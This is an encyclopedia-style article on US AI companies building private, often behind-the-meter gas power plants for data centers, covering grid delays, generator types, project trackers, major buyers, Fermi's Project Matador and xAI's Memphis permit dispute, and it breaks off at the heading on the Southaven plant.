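# Private off-grid gas power plants for AI data centers in the United States

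## Why AI companies build their own gas plants

In August 2026 Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported that US technology companies were building their own gas-fired power plants beside their data centers because a private plant let them open sooner (*AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom*, published by the South African broadcaster eNCA). Cleanview, a research firm that tracks such projects, had found about 60 data centers with plans for a combined 97 gigawatts (GW) of generation into the early 2030s, roughly the installed capacity of Mexico. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), or about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to AFP, the practice began as an oddity in 2024, when Elon Musk's company xAI trucked mobile gas turbines to a site in Memphis. Two years later nearly every hyperscaler (the largest cloud and data center companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and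 Meta) was pursuing it, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had signed leases for more than 10 GW of such power. Texas led the states with more than 40 GW of announced plants. AFP estimated that all the planned plants together would emit over 200 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. By October the announced total was above 100 GW, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* by Cleanview's chief executive, Thomas (2026).

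### What the meter divides

A generator is "behind the meter" if it is on the customer's side of the electricity meter, which measures the power passing between the customer's wires and the grid. The term describes only the generator's location, so a data center with a gas plant behind its meter may also draw power from the grid, sell power to it, or have no connection to it. People in the industry nevertheless use "behind the meter", "off-grid" and "islanded" interchangeably, which contributes to disagreement about how many such plants there are.

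Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and data center industries, sort data centers by their connection to the public grid in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A grid-supplied site gets its power from the grid and has generators only for emergencies. A grid-parallel site can run on its own plant and the grid at the same time. An export-only site runs on its own plant and may send surplus power to the grid, but may not draw power from it. An off-grid site has no operating connection to the grid.

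The term "grid-parallel" covers a wide range of arrangements. In their example, a data center needs 1,000 MW. If it has a 250 MW plant and the right to import 1,000 MW, it is an ordinary grid customer that makes a quarter of its own power. If it instead has a 1,200 MW plant and the right to import only 250 MW, it must make at least 750 MW itself at full load. If the whole plant stops, it has to find 750 MW elsewhere or switch off that much load.

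Export-only sites are connected to the grid, although they look off-grid. The data center's supply runs through the plant's grid connection, so it shares the grid's frequency and is steadied by the inertia of the other generators on the network. "Islanded" describes an operating state rather than a type of site. A data center with a grid connection is islanded whenever its breaker is open and it runs on its own generators.

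A plant behind the meter can also be an existing one. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement for an existing 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County to supply a 760 MW data center directly. Because this takes power away from everyone else, such approvals have required the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power, and the plant to return its full output to the public grid, within 30 minutes of an order from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid.

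Press reports, including AFP's, call many sites "off-grid" that have a grid connection or expect one. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) calls the same plants off-grid in its headline and behind the meter in its figures. xAI's first Memphis site, the usual example of an off-grid data center, began off-grid but now has a grid connection, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The same article reports that Cleanview's list at the time had 59 data centers and about 90 GW, while Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risk, counted only 12 projects, with 10.6 GW, in which on-site power was the main supply. The two firms may well differ in more than their definitions, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution with the term.

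### Bridges and islands

Bridge power is on-site generation that a company means to run only until its grid connection arrives. The generators can then serve as backup, in place of the diesel generators that a data center would otherwise buy. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed ten turbines totaling 360 MW so that OpenAI could start work before the full connection was ready. At El Paso, 813 small generators totaling 366 MW will supply Meta off-grid for five years and may then join the local utility's network. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* describes both projects and says that bridge power suits training AI models better than serving them to customers. A training run that loses power can resume from its last saved state, whereas a customer in the middle of a request loses the service.

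Rhodium Group's *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework* (2026) models a bridge as seven years of gas power, a good part of a data center's useful life, followed by a grid connection. The expected wait for the grid also affects what operators buy. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who expect a connection within about two years tend to order backup generators at the start. Those who expect to wait much longer often leave them out, since a backup fleet costs about $1 million per megawatt and would sit idle for years.

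Other companies plan to stay off the grid permanently. Joule Capital Partners has ordered 4 GW of engines for a campus in Utah with no utility connection. Some suppliers, such as VoltaGrid, urge everyone to do the same. VoltaGrid owns and runs gas engines for its customers and sells them power under long contracts, much as a utility would, so it has a financial interest in their staying off the grid.

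Sources disagree about whether most on-site plants are temporary bridges or permanent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judge that most are bridges. But in an April 2026 survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power, 80% of respondents considered on-site power "permanent infrastructure rather than a temporary bridge", as Energy Central reported. Apart from Bloom's commercial interest, the result is weaker than it looks because a plant that becomes a backup after five years is also permanent infrastructure.

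It can be just as unclear whether an individual project will stay off the grid. In Bowling Green, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building an off-grid 350 MW plant for Meta under a ten-year contract. But Thomas found on satellite images that the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Meta has told local politicians that it will pay for substations and transmission lines. He concludes that Meta will eventually connect to the grid. That seems right, but nothing obliges the company to stop burning gas when it does. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF described the broader worry to Newsroom America as "fossil fuel lock-in".

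### Why a grid connection takes years

Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026) estimates that a data center takes 12 to 24 months to build, while the grid infrastructure to power it takes 36 to 84 months.

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so before a utility can agree to serve a new customer of several hundred megawatts, it has to study how that customer would affect the network. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection*, written for the US Department of Energy, that utilities have usually handled these requests one by one, without the standard queue that exists for new power plants, and often knew little about how fast the computers' demand would swing. They add that planners have often assumed a data center draws its maximum at all times, including the hours of peak demand, which nearly guarantees that the study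 will find a need for upgrades. Planners have some reason to be cautious. In Virginia, brief disturbances on the grid have made data centers switch to their backup systems all at once, leaving the network with more power than customers were using.

Next, someone has to build the infrastructure required by the study. Powell and colleagues note that new transmission lines typically take five to ten years. Most manufacturers take two to four years to supply large transformers, which step the voltage up or down, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a utility offers, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later changes the date to 2029 because it cannot get the transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility often pays no penalty for the delay.

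The grid also needs enough generation to supply the lines. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, buys generating capacity in advance by auction, and its December 2025 auction fell 6,623 MW short of its reserve target. New gas plants for the grid will not fill such gaps quickly. Turbines and their transformers now take three to four years each, up from a historical norm of about 18 months, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the whole country to add less than 10 GW of gas generation a year in 2026 and 2027.

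Connecting to the grid would be slow even if every request were for a real project, but the queue is full of projects that will never be built. A developer who does not know which utility can deliver power first has good reason to apply to several, and usually risks little by doing so. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, and that the applicants behind 68% of that capacity did not control the land they proposed to build on. Powell and colleagues cite analysts who think there may be as many as ten requests for every data center that is eventually built. Utilities study many of these requests as if they were real. When an applicant withdraws, engineers must redo their studies for the others in line, which lengthens the wait and gives developers more reason to file extra applications.

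Requests to connect large power users to the Texas grid, run by ERCOT, rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW a year later. By June 2026 they had reached 438 GW, almost 90% of it for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By then, ERCOT said the flood of requests had made its own demand forecasts wrong (ABC13 Houston, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). State regulators approved a new procedure that month for studying projects in groups, beginning with a "Batch Zero". In early August, with the queue at an estimated 474 GW, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in it, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effect on the community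 could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit may well remove projects that would never be built, but its immediate effect that summer was to make the real ones wait longer.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave six grid operators, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US demand, 60 days to show that their rules connect large customers quickly and protect other ratepayers. In *Large Load Reform*, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist assessed each operator's rules on the commission's five criteria and found them plausibly adequate in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect piecemeal change over several years. One promising reform is to connect a data center early if it agrees to use less power when supply is short. The Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid in part of the central US, adopted this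 in September 2025, but few other operators have anything comparable yet.

Connecting a new US data center to the grid now takes more than four years on average, according to industry analysis cited in Enlit World's *Why AI Data Centres Are Turning to Off-Grid Gas Solutions* (2026). Majkut and colleagues put the wait in the worst regions at seven years. Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, is one of these regions, although Electrical Contractor gives seven years as the average there for a 100 MW connection and Thomas gives it as the maximum. In central Ohio, AEP told PJM in late 2025 that it could not reliably serve any of 13 GW of new data center demand before the last quarter of 2031. A five-year figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also circulates, but it measures how long new power plants take to get through their own queue and start operating, not how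 long data centers wait to connect.

### The machines

A company that will not wait can choose among five kinds of generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator on the ground. An industrial turbine works the same way but is designed for use on the ground; it runs cooler, costs less to service and is somewhat less fuel-efficient. A reciprocating engine is a piston engine like a car's, but much larger and fueled by natural gas. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through an electrochemical reaction, without burning it. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam that drives a second turbine, so it gets more electricity from the same amount of gas.

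The table uses figures that Pandey and colleagues published in December 2025, except where Rabobank (May 2026) or Holbrook and colleagues (September 2026) provide newer ones. Fuel use is in British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a machine that burns 6,824 Btu per kilowatt-hour is 50% efficient.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Delivery time | Capital cost per kW | Fuel use (Btu per kWh) | Sources |
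|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–115 MW | 18–36 months in late 2025; new orders now possibly past 2030 | $1,700–2,000 | about 8,500–10,200 | Pandey and colleagues; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months in late 2025, less if used; new orders now possibly past 2030 | $1,500–1,800 | about 8,500–10,200, toward the upper end | Pandey and colleagues; Holbrook and colleagues |
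| Reciprocating engine | 0.5–20 MW | 12–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | 8,000–9,000 | Holbrook and colleagues; Rabobank |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW, in banks of many | from about 3 months | $3,000–4,000 | 6,000–7,000 | Pandey and colleagues; Rabobank |
| Combined-cycle plant | about 400 MW per large gas turbine | 3–7 years | $2,300–2,500 | about 5,700 | Holbrook and colleagues; Rabobank; Pandey and colleagues |

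Some of these entries are less certain than others. The fuel figures for the two simple-cycle turbines, which do not use their exhaust, are calculated from two statements by Pandey and colleagues, that a large combined-cycle plant exceeds 60% efficiency and that adding the steam stage makes a turbine 50 to 80% more efficient. Delivery times for small turbines are the least certain. In May, Rabobank still gave one to two years for aeroderivatives. By September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that turbines had sold out and that the first free factory slots were after 2030, but they were describing turbines in general, and small ones may be available sooner. Oracle, a large customer, has cited the three-month delivery time for fuel cells. Bloom, which makes nearly all of them, could produce only about 1 GW a year in mid-2026.

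These prices are for generating capacity, and a data center needs more of it than its computers use, because the plant must also power the cooling and include spare generators. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete plant costs around $5 billion for an off-grid data center with 1 GW of IT capacity (power for the computers alone).

### Why buyers accept worse machines

A combined-cycle plant burns about a third less gas than a piston engine for the same electricity, so a utility that plans to run a plant for decades will usually choose one. But of the 59 projects Thomas reviewed in June 2026, only one planned to install heavy-duty turbines, the kind that large combined-cycle plants use, on its site. Rabobank's longer list of announced projects includes 27.2 GW of heavy-duty turbines, its largest category, but the bank expects none to deliver power in the near term.

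AI companies build their own gas plants because waiting for power costs them more than fuel does. Rabobank puts all power at 10 to 15% of the total cost of owning a data center, so a 50% rise in the gas bill adds only a few percent to the total. A finished building without electricity earns nothing while its expensive chips age, and Pandey and colleagues estimate the lost revenue in billions of dollars. SemiAnalysis has customers in this business and writes about it with some enthusiasm, but Rabobank, which might have to lend against these plants, reaches the same conclusion. It reports that buyers choose the workable machine they can get running soonest, even when a better one exists.

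Small machines are also quicker to install. A truck can carry them and a crew can often install them in weeks, while a large combined-cycle plant needs about two years of construction and testing after the turbine arrives. They also need less spare capacity. If a data center depends on one 400 MW turbine, a single fault cuts all its power, and the obvious backup is a second turbine of the same size. With twenty 20 MW units, one or two extra are enough. Engines lose less efficiency than turbines at partial load, which is how a plant with spare units normally runs. Machines that reach full output within about ten minutes are also better suited to backup once the grid connection arrives than a combined-cycle plant, which takes half an hour or more.

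But a company that builds its own plant takes over work that a utility used to do. According to S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026), the data center operator takes on risks including the plant's capital, operating and reliability risks. A campus that runs on 2.5 MW engines may need hundreds of them, and each needs oil changes and overhauls. The plant may also be delayed, since an air permit can take a year or more even in Texas, one of the faster states.

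Data center developers have lately chosen generators more for their availability than for their other merits. Gas turbine blades must withstand extreme heat, so they are cast as single crystals of nickel alloy, and four Western companies make nearly all of them, for jet engines as well as power plants. Turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember the last boom and the later slump. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 but made less than 10 GW in its worst years between 2017 and 2022. Piston engines run cooler and consist mostly of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum, and few utilities compete for them, so orders have shifted to engines. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data center orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, according to Holbrook and colleagues. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft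 company that had never sold a generator.

Slots in turbine makers' order books now trade on a resale market. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price for the slot, or 46% more with all costs included. Holbrook and colleagues report that some slot holders have no data center for a turbine.

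## How many plants are planned, under construction and running

The firms that track on-site gas plants accept different kinds of evidence, and from mid-2026 their totals ranged from 75 to 189 GW. About 5 GW was running by October. An equipment order does not prove that anyone will build a plant, because some buyers have no data center for their turbines, and a press release is even weaker evidence.

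### How the trackers count

Cleanview reads permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases to try to work out which machines each developer has bought. Air permits are especially useful because they often list turbine models. The firm also checks satellite images to see whether construction has started. For its first report, in February 2026, Thomas found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of 46 projects. Most of the press releases promised a mix of sources that included renewables, but about 75% of the equipment he could identify ran on gas, and almost no developer planned to build renewables in the short term.

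BloombergNEF counts projects using permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Its March count was global, but almost 90% of the projects were in the United States. By August it was tracking 99 proposed plants in 22 states. Day and Chediak used that list to estimate carbon emissions in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026), and cautioned that it includes some phantom projects and some that are unlikely to be built.

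Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count only binding orders for generators to run AI data centers from behind the meter, not announcements. Buyers placed more than 25% of these orders in the second quarter of 2026.

Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide, measures how much of the gas-fired capacity under development in the United States is meant to serve data centers on-site. That share grew from 5% at the end of 2024 to 39% a year later, according to Elliott and Stevens' *Why tech giants are ditching the power grid*. By mid-2026 it was half, or 189 of 378 GW, according to Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*.

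| Tracker and date (2026) | What it counts | Total | Operating | Under construction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February | 46 US data centers | 56 GW | – | – | Thomas |
| Cleanview, June | 59 US data centers | about 90 GW | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW | Thomas |
| Cleanview, August | about 60 US data centers | 97 GW | – | – | AFP |
| Cleanview, October | more than 100 US plants | over 115 GW | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | Newsroom America |
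| BloombergNEF, March | 115 projects worldwide | 114 GW | 2 GW | about 7.5 GW | Bloomberg |
| BloombergNEF, August | 99 proposed US plants | 126 GW | – | – | Day and Chediak |
| SemiAnalysis, September | binding equipment orders | 75 GW | about 3 GW of IT capacity by year end | – | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Global Energy Monitor, mid-year | US gas capacity for on-site data center use | 189 GW | – | – | Human Progress |

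In late November, Newsroom America was still using the October figures. Cleanview's totals rise partly because the firm finds some projects late. In February, Thomas said developers had announced about 50 GW of capacity during 2025. By June he had raised that figure to nearly 57 GW.

### Announced, permitted, ordered

In June, 60% of the capacity on Thomas's list had only been announced or was in early planning, and another 36% had a permit but construction had not started. Developers were building plants at six sites and running them at four. Elliott and Stevens had written earlier in the year that most of the planned off-grid plants were under construction or about to be, but Cleanview's count does not support this. Texas had by far the most announced capacity, but Ohio had the most under construction, with 736 MW at projects for Meta and the developer EdgeConneX.

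A developer can get a permit without showing that it has a customer, a loan or a gas supply, so SemiAnalysis does not treat a permit as a sign that a project will go ahead. Holbrook and colleagues found a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas whose developer paid a $900 fee and had its authorization in less than four weeks. The state had checked only that the equipment fit a standard set of emission limits. Gas contracts are better evidence. The Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted for only enough gas to run about 750 MW. Its developer may sign more gas contracts later, or may have asked for a larger permit than it needs.

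The term "under construction" is also unclear. BloombergNEF counted about 7.5 GW under construction in March, and Cleanview counted 1.1 GW three months later. Part of the difference probably comes from how each firm defines the term. In his forecast for 2027, Thomas lists about 7.8 GW of projects as under construction, but he notes that he means the whole data center. At some of these sites, builders were putting up the computer halls, but satellite images showed no generators. If BloombergNEF also counts a plant from the day work starts on its campus, its 7.5 GW is close to Thomas's 7.8 GW.

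Global Energy Monitor's total is about 50% larger than BloombergNEF's, a gap that is harder to explain. The nonprofit may count projects at an earlier stage. It also reports 52 GW of US gas capacity under construction, but that includes ordinary power plants for the grid. Thomas estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 57 GW of the 189 GW would start operating. This is only a rough guide, because few of the past projects were private plants for a single customer.

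### Vantage's plant in Virginia

A site's generating capacity also differs from its computing capacity. Vantage Data Centers runs an off-grid plant in Sterling, Virginia, in the middle of the state's main data center district. Cleanview's *Vantage VA2* lists eight gas turbines of 16.5 MW each, for a nameplate capacity (the most they could produce together) of 132 MW. The site's computing (IT) capacity is 96 MW.

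The larger OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, needs a bigger margin, with 2.58 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Vantage therefore has about 1.4 MW of generators for each megawatt of computers, and the Texas campus about 1.8 MW. At those ratios, the 3 GW of IT capacity that Holbrook and colleagues expect by the end of 2026 would need between 4.1 and 5.5 GW of generators. Cleanview's October figure of 4.9 GW falls inside that range, so the two firms roughly agree on how much is running. (Holbrook and colleagues are not quite consistent about the date. They also write that the 3 GW is running already.)

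Vantage's plant took three years and four months from permit application to completion, about as long as the faster grid connections take. The company applied for an air permit in May 2022, received it sixteen months later from the state's environmental regulator (Virginia DEQ, 2023), and finished construction in September 2025. But grid connections take much longer in Northern Virginia, and Vantage is still on the waiting list of the utility, Dominion Energy. The company says it will replace the turbines with grid power when its turn comes, though it has given no date.

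The turbines run around the clock, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council's *Clouds of Data and Pollution*, and the nearest residents live a few hundred feet away. Members of a nearby homeowners' association call the noise intolerable and say they can hear it indoors. Loudoun County has received a dozen complaints in 2026 but has found no violation of its 55-decibel limit. The county is considering a change because the limit applies to overall loudness and does not account for the low hum that turbines produce.

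The Council, a conservation group, also commissioned a study of the site's fine-particle pollution, which estimated the health damage at $53 million to $99 million a year. That estimate assumes the turbines and diesel generators emit as much as their permit allows. Vantage says it emits far less, which would make the damage smaller, but a regulator that grants such a permit accepts that the damage could be that high.

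### The main buyers

Nearly all the large AI companies now have a stake in at least one of these plants. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* that Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer in June to one of the largest by October. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to a count by Holbrook and colleagues. They describe Google as historically the most reluctant of the group, but it has ordered turbines and fuel cells.

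The table gives one project for each company. The capacities are for generators, not computers.

| Company | Project | On-site capacity | Latest reported stage | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County, Texas | 2.58 GW of piston engines | about to start operating, September 2026 | Thomas; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Texas campus with financial backing from Google | over 1.5 GW | planned, September 2026 | Holbrook and colleagues |
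| xAI | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis and Southaven | 1.5 GW of turbines | operating, June 2026 | Thomas |
| Meta | Socrates North and South, New Albany, Ohio | 0.4 GW | under construction, June 2026 | Thomas |
| Microsoft | Chevron's plant in West Texas | 2.7 GW | under construction, August 2026 | Holbrook and colleagues; Day and Chediak |
| Amazon | Pecos County, Texas | over 10 GW together with Microsoft's plant | proposed, August 2026 | Day and Chediak |
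| Google | Goodnight campus, Armstrong County, Texas | 0.93 GW of aeroderivative turbines | deployment under way, September 2026 | Thomas; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Oracle | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 GW of fuel cells | air permit on hold, September 2026 | Thomas; Holbrook and colleagues |

Adding up such a list by company counts some plants twice. Oracle leases the computers at both Shackelford County and Project Jupiter to OpenAI, under contracts worth over $150 billion, so each plant could be listed under either company. Some commitments are also less firm than they appear. As of June, Google had confirmed that it was working with the developer Crusoe at Goodnight, but had not publicly agreed to buy the gas plant's power.

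### No tenant, no loan, no deposit

A few million dollars used to be enough to apply for a grid connection and develop a credible site, even a gigawatt one. Cheap connections of that size no longer exist, according to Holbrook and colleagues, because a new data center that large now needs new generation too. An off-grid developer has always had to pay for a whole power plant, which costs billions, and much of the difficulty is the order in which the money has to arrive. Manufacturers want a deposit before they will reserve a generator. A developer without billions of its own has to borrow, and lenders want to see a long-term contract with a customer that can certainly pay. The customer, usually a hyperscaler or an AI company, wants a believable opening date before it signs, but the developer cannot give one until it has paid the deposit. While the developer tries to secure a customer and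 a loan, other buyers take the delivery slots and its opening date slips further.

Holbrook and colleagues describe several solutions to this problem. xAI bought generators for its own computers, most likely with its shareholders' money, so it didn't need a tenant or a project loan. Some large data center developers build the power plant themselves and include it in the price of the building, which then often exceeds $20 million per megawatt. Others bring in a power company, and the customer signs one contract for the building and another for electricity. This arrangement is easier to finance, but the customer risks having to pay for one while waiting for the other.

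Power companies such as VoltaGrid and Williams have grown quickly because they can pay for a plant up front and recover the cost over a long contract. Williams' agreement with Meta in Ohio runs for at least ten years. "Whether they use it or not, we will get paid," its chief executive, Chad Zamarin, told Elliott and Stevens.

Some developers buy equipment before they have a tenant. At Homer City, Pennsylvania, the developer of a 4.5 GW plant expected its first turbines in June 2026 although it had announced no main tenant. Joule, the Utah developer, had 455 MW of equipment due by late 2026, but it had no tenant and would have no building ready for use before 2027. These developers are betting that available power will attract a customer. It may, because AI companies are short of power, but until then the developers are paying for equipment that earns no revenue.

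A project with a signed tenant can still face delays. Permits have delayed projects in New Jersey and New Mexico, and a plant with its generators on-site still needs transformers, switchgear and a pipeline that can deliver enough gas. Builders are also short of workers. SemiAnalysis estimates that data center construction will lack 288,000 workers in 2027, and electricians account for about 30% of the hours worked on such sites. A piston-engine plant also needs many electricians, so it competes for them with the data center it supplies.

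### Project Matador

Fermi America progressed unusually far without a tenant. Toby Neugebauer, an energy investor, and Rick Perry, a former Texas governor and US energy secretary, founded the company to build Project Matador, a data center campus near Amarillo, Texas, with its own power supply. They first proposed 11 GW of capacity and later 17 GW. According to Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*, the company went public in October 2025 with no revenue and no signed tenant. It raised about $746 million, and investors valued it at nearly $20 billion. The first phase was supposed to have 1.1 GW of gas power and 2.6 million square feet of data center space by the end of 2026, according to CoStar's *Boardroom dustup casts shadow over plans for West Texas mega data center*.

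Fermi told investors that on-site construction began in the third quarter of 2025, according to AJ Bell's *Fermi kicks off Matador build with 'strong' third-quarter foundation*. Cleanview dates the first land clearing to October, in the fourth quarter. In November, a prospective tenant that Fermi did not name agreed to advance up to $150 million toward construction. It withdrew from the agreement in December, before Fermi had drawn any of the money, and Fermi's shares fell by about a third. The prospective tenant was still considering a lease then, according to Bisnow's *Rick Perry's Fermi Loses $150M In Construction Funding From Prospective Tenant*, but Fermi still had no tenant at the end of March.

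Texas regulators approved 93 gas turbines for Fermi's Matador site in February 2026, according to *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play* (Plautz, 2026). Fermi had said it paused construction to wait for this approval. But satellite images from April showed nearly the same cleared land as in February and no data center buildings. By comparison, Crusoe finished the shell of its first building at Abilene six months after breaking ground. In June, Fermi's website still described Matador as under construction, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

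Fermi had bought, leased or reserved about 2 GW of turbines, some of them with borrowed money. AJ Bell's *Fermi secures $500 million loan to support energy campus build-out* describes a "non-recourse" loan for three large Siemens turbines, which normally means that if the borrower defaults, the lender can take the machines but not the company's other assets. A developer without a tenant generally cannot borrow, but a lender can risk money on a scarce turbine because someone else will buy it. A half-built campus is much harder to sell. In March, Fermi's finance chief told investors that the company would not spend heavily on construction before it had a tenant, and that it might have to give up turbines to save cash.

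In April the board dismissed Neugebauer as chief executive for what it called serious misconduct. He sued, claiming his removal was improper. The finance chief also left, and the company's market value fell to about $3.4 billion.

In August, Fermi signed a framework agreement with Hillcore to build about 2.6 GW of generation at the site, according to *Hillcore to build 2.6GW power complex at Fermi Matador site in US* (Pattanaik, 2026). TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, may also lease 222 MW. But on September 22, Fermi (2026) announced that the two companies had moved the lease's closing date to October 31 because they were still discussing a guaranty, a promise by someone to pay if the tenant cannot. Lenders would presumably want one, since TensorWave is a young company and not a hyperscaler.

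The lease would cover less than a tenth of the capacity of the plant Hillcore is to build, and about 1% of the 17 GW that Fermi has advertised. Fermi cannot meet the original date. At Abilene, Crusoe needed 13 months of round-the-clock work to get from the first walls to a running data center. If Fermi had started building the day after the new closing date and matched that pace, it would have opened its first hall around the end of 2027.

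### The turbine backlog

If Matador fails, its turbines will probably run elsewhere. Early in 2026 manufacturers were quoting waits as long as five to seven years for a new turbine. Developers pay a premium for another company's delivery slot because it can get them a turbine within about two years. Some sellers had projects that failed. Others never had a site, and ordered turbines or signed minimum-purchase agreements because they expected the price to rise. Holbrook and colleagues find this speculation mainly in orders for gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, and note that some speculators have profited.

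When a developer abandons a plant, a project tracker should remove it, but the order for its generating equipment can be transferred to another site. A total based on orders therefore changes less than one based on announcements, but it is a weaker guide to where the plants will be. SemiAnalysis assigns orders to projects, which should exclude most buyers with no site, but it is unclear how much of its 75 GW, if any, belongs to such buyers.

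The backlog will last as long as manufacturers hesitate to expand. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy worry that demand will have weakened by the time a new production line is ready, according to Elliott and Stevens. Baker Hughes, an oilfield services company that makes smaller turbines, expects demand to hold up for at least several years. Engine makers are more willing to expand. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, could produce 3.5 GW of them a year in 2025 and plans to nearly triple that, to about 10 GW, by 2030. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Caterpillar has the largest share of the projects on Cleanview's list, at 33%.

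### Testing Cleanview's forecast

In June, Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be running by the end of 2026. Four months later, Cleanview counted 4.9 GW. The forecast was too low if the two figures measure the same thing, which they mostly seem to. The June count consisted of xAI's turbines (1,498 MW), ten turbines at Abilene (360 MW) and Vantage's eight (132 MW). The Vantage figure is its turbines' nameplate capacity, not its computers' demand, and Cleanview's new tracker also counts nameplate capacity. The tracker separately lists the power a plant can reliably deliver, where a developer or permit discloses it.

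The tracker does differ in giving each generator its own status, so a plant can be partly operating and partly under construction. It also includes plants that had escaped notice, such as one at the data center company Novva's site in West Jordan, Utah. Thomas says that plant had recently started up with almost no press coverage and was already among the largest in the country. He had not named it in June among the main additions he expected that year.

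Thomas wrote in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report, which would make it a little under 4 GW, but the published total is 4.9 GW. Cleanview may have revised its June figure upward when it built the tracker. The forecast of 3.2 GW was well below both estimates of operating capacity.

The figures for construction are much further apart. Cleanview counted 1.1 GW under construction in June and 15.8 GW in October, more than fourteen times as much. Thomas wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which would give only 4 to 5 GW. If his growth rate is right, Cleanview must have changed what it counts as under construction, revised the June figure, or both, so the difference between the counts is not all new construction.

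Thomas estimated that 5 to 13 GW would be running at the end of 2027. The lower figure, which Thomas reached by assuming that many projects would be late, now looks far too pessimistic, since developers had almost reached it by October 2026. For the upper figure, Thomas assumed that every project with a signed tenant would open on time, but at least one large project will be late. Holbrook and colleagues expect Project Jupiter, which accounts for 2.45 GW of Thomas's list, to reach full output only in mid-2028. But in September they expected the Shackelford County campus to start operating very soon, while Thomas had thought most of its power unlikely before 2027. To reach 13 GW, developers would have to finish about half of the 15.8 GW now under construction in the fourteen months after October. That is possible if most of those sites already have generators, but unlikely if many have only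 buildings.

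## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: the dispute over permits

xAI ran about three-quarters of the on-site gas power operating at US data centers in June 2026, by Thomas's count. It got ahead partly by running turbines on trailers without air permits. Regulators in Memphis and Mississippi had accepted that it did not need the permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the Mississippi turbines. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled that those turbines are not exempt as mobile machines, but she has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI.

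### Colossus 1 in Memphis

In 2024 xAI turned a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis into the Colossus 1 data center and powered it with rented turbines on trailers. The site eventually had 35 turbines with a combined output of about 422 MW, according to the website Live in the Future. They burned gas around the clock to run 100,000 Nvidia chips, a number that xAI later doubled. Residents of nearby Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood, fought the turbines, which had not gone through any of the review a new power plant normally gets.

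xAI applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit to keep 15 of the turbines permanently. County officials accepted the theory that large gas turbines are "nonroad engines", the legal category for machines such as bulldozers, and so need no permit before installation. When opponents challenged the permit, the county's Air Pollution Control Board upheld it in December 2025 by six votes to one, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an online collection of records on the dispute. The board treated the challenge as moot, so its vote did little to settle whether the theory was right.

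### The second plant, in Southaven

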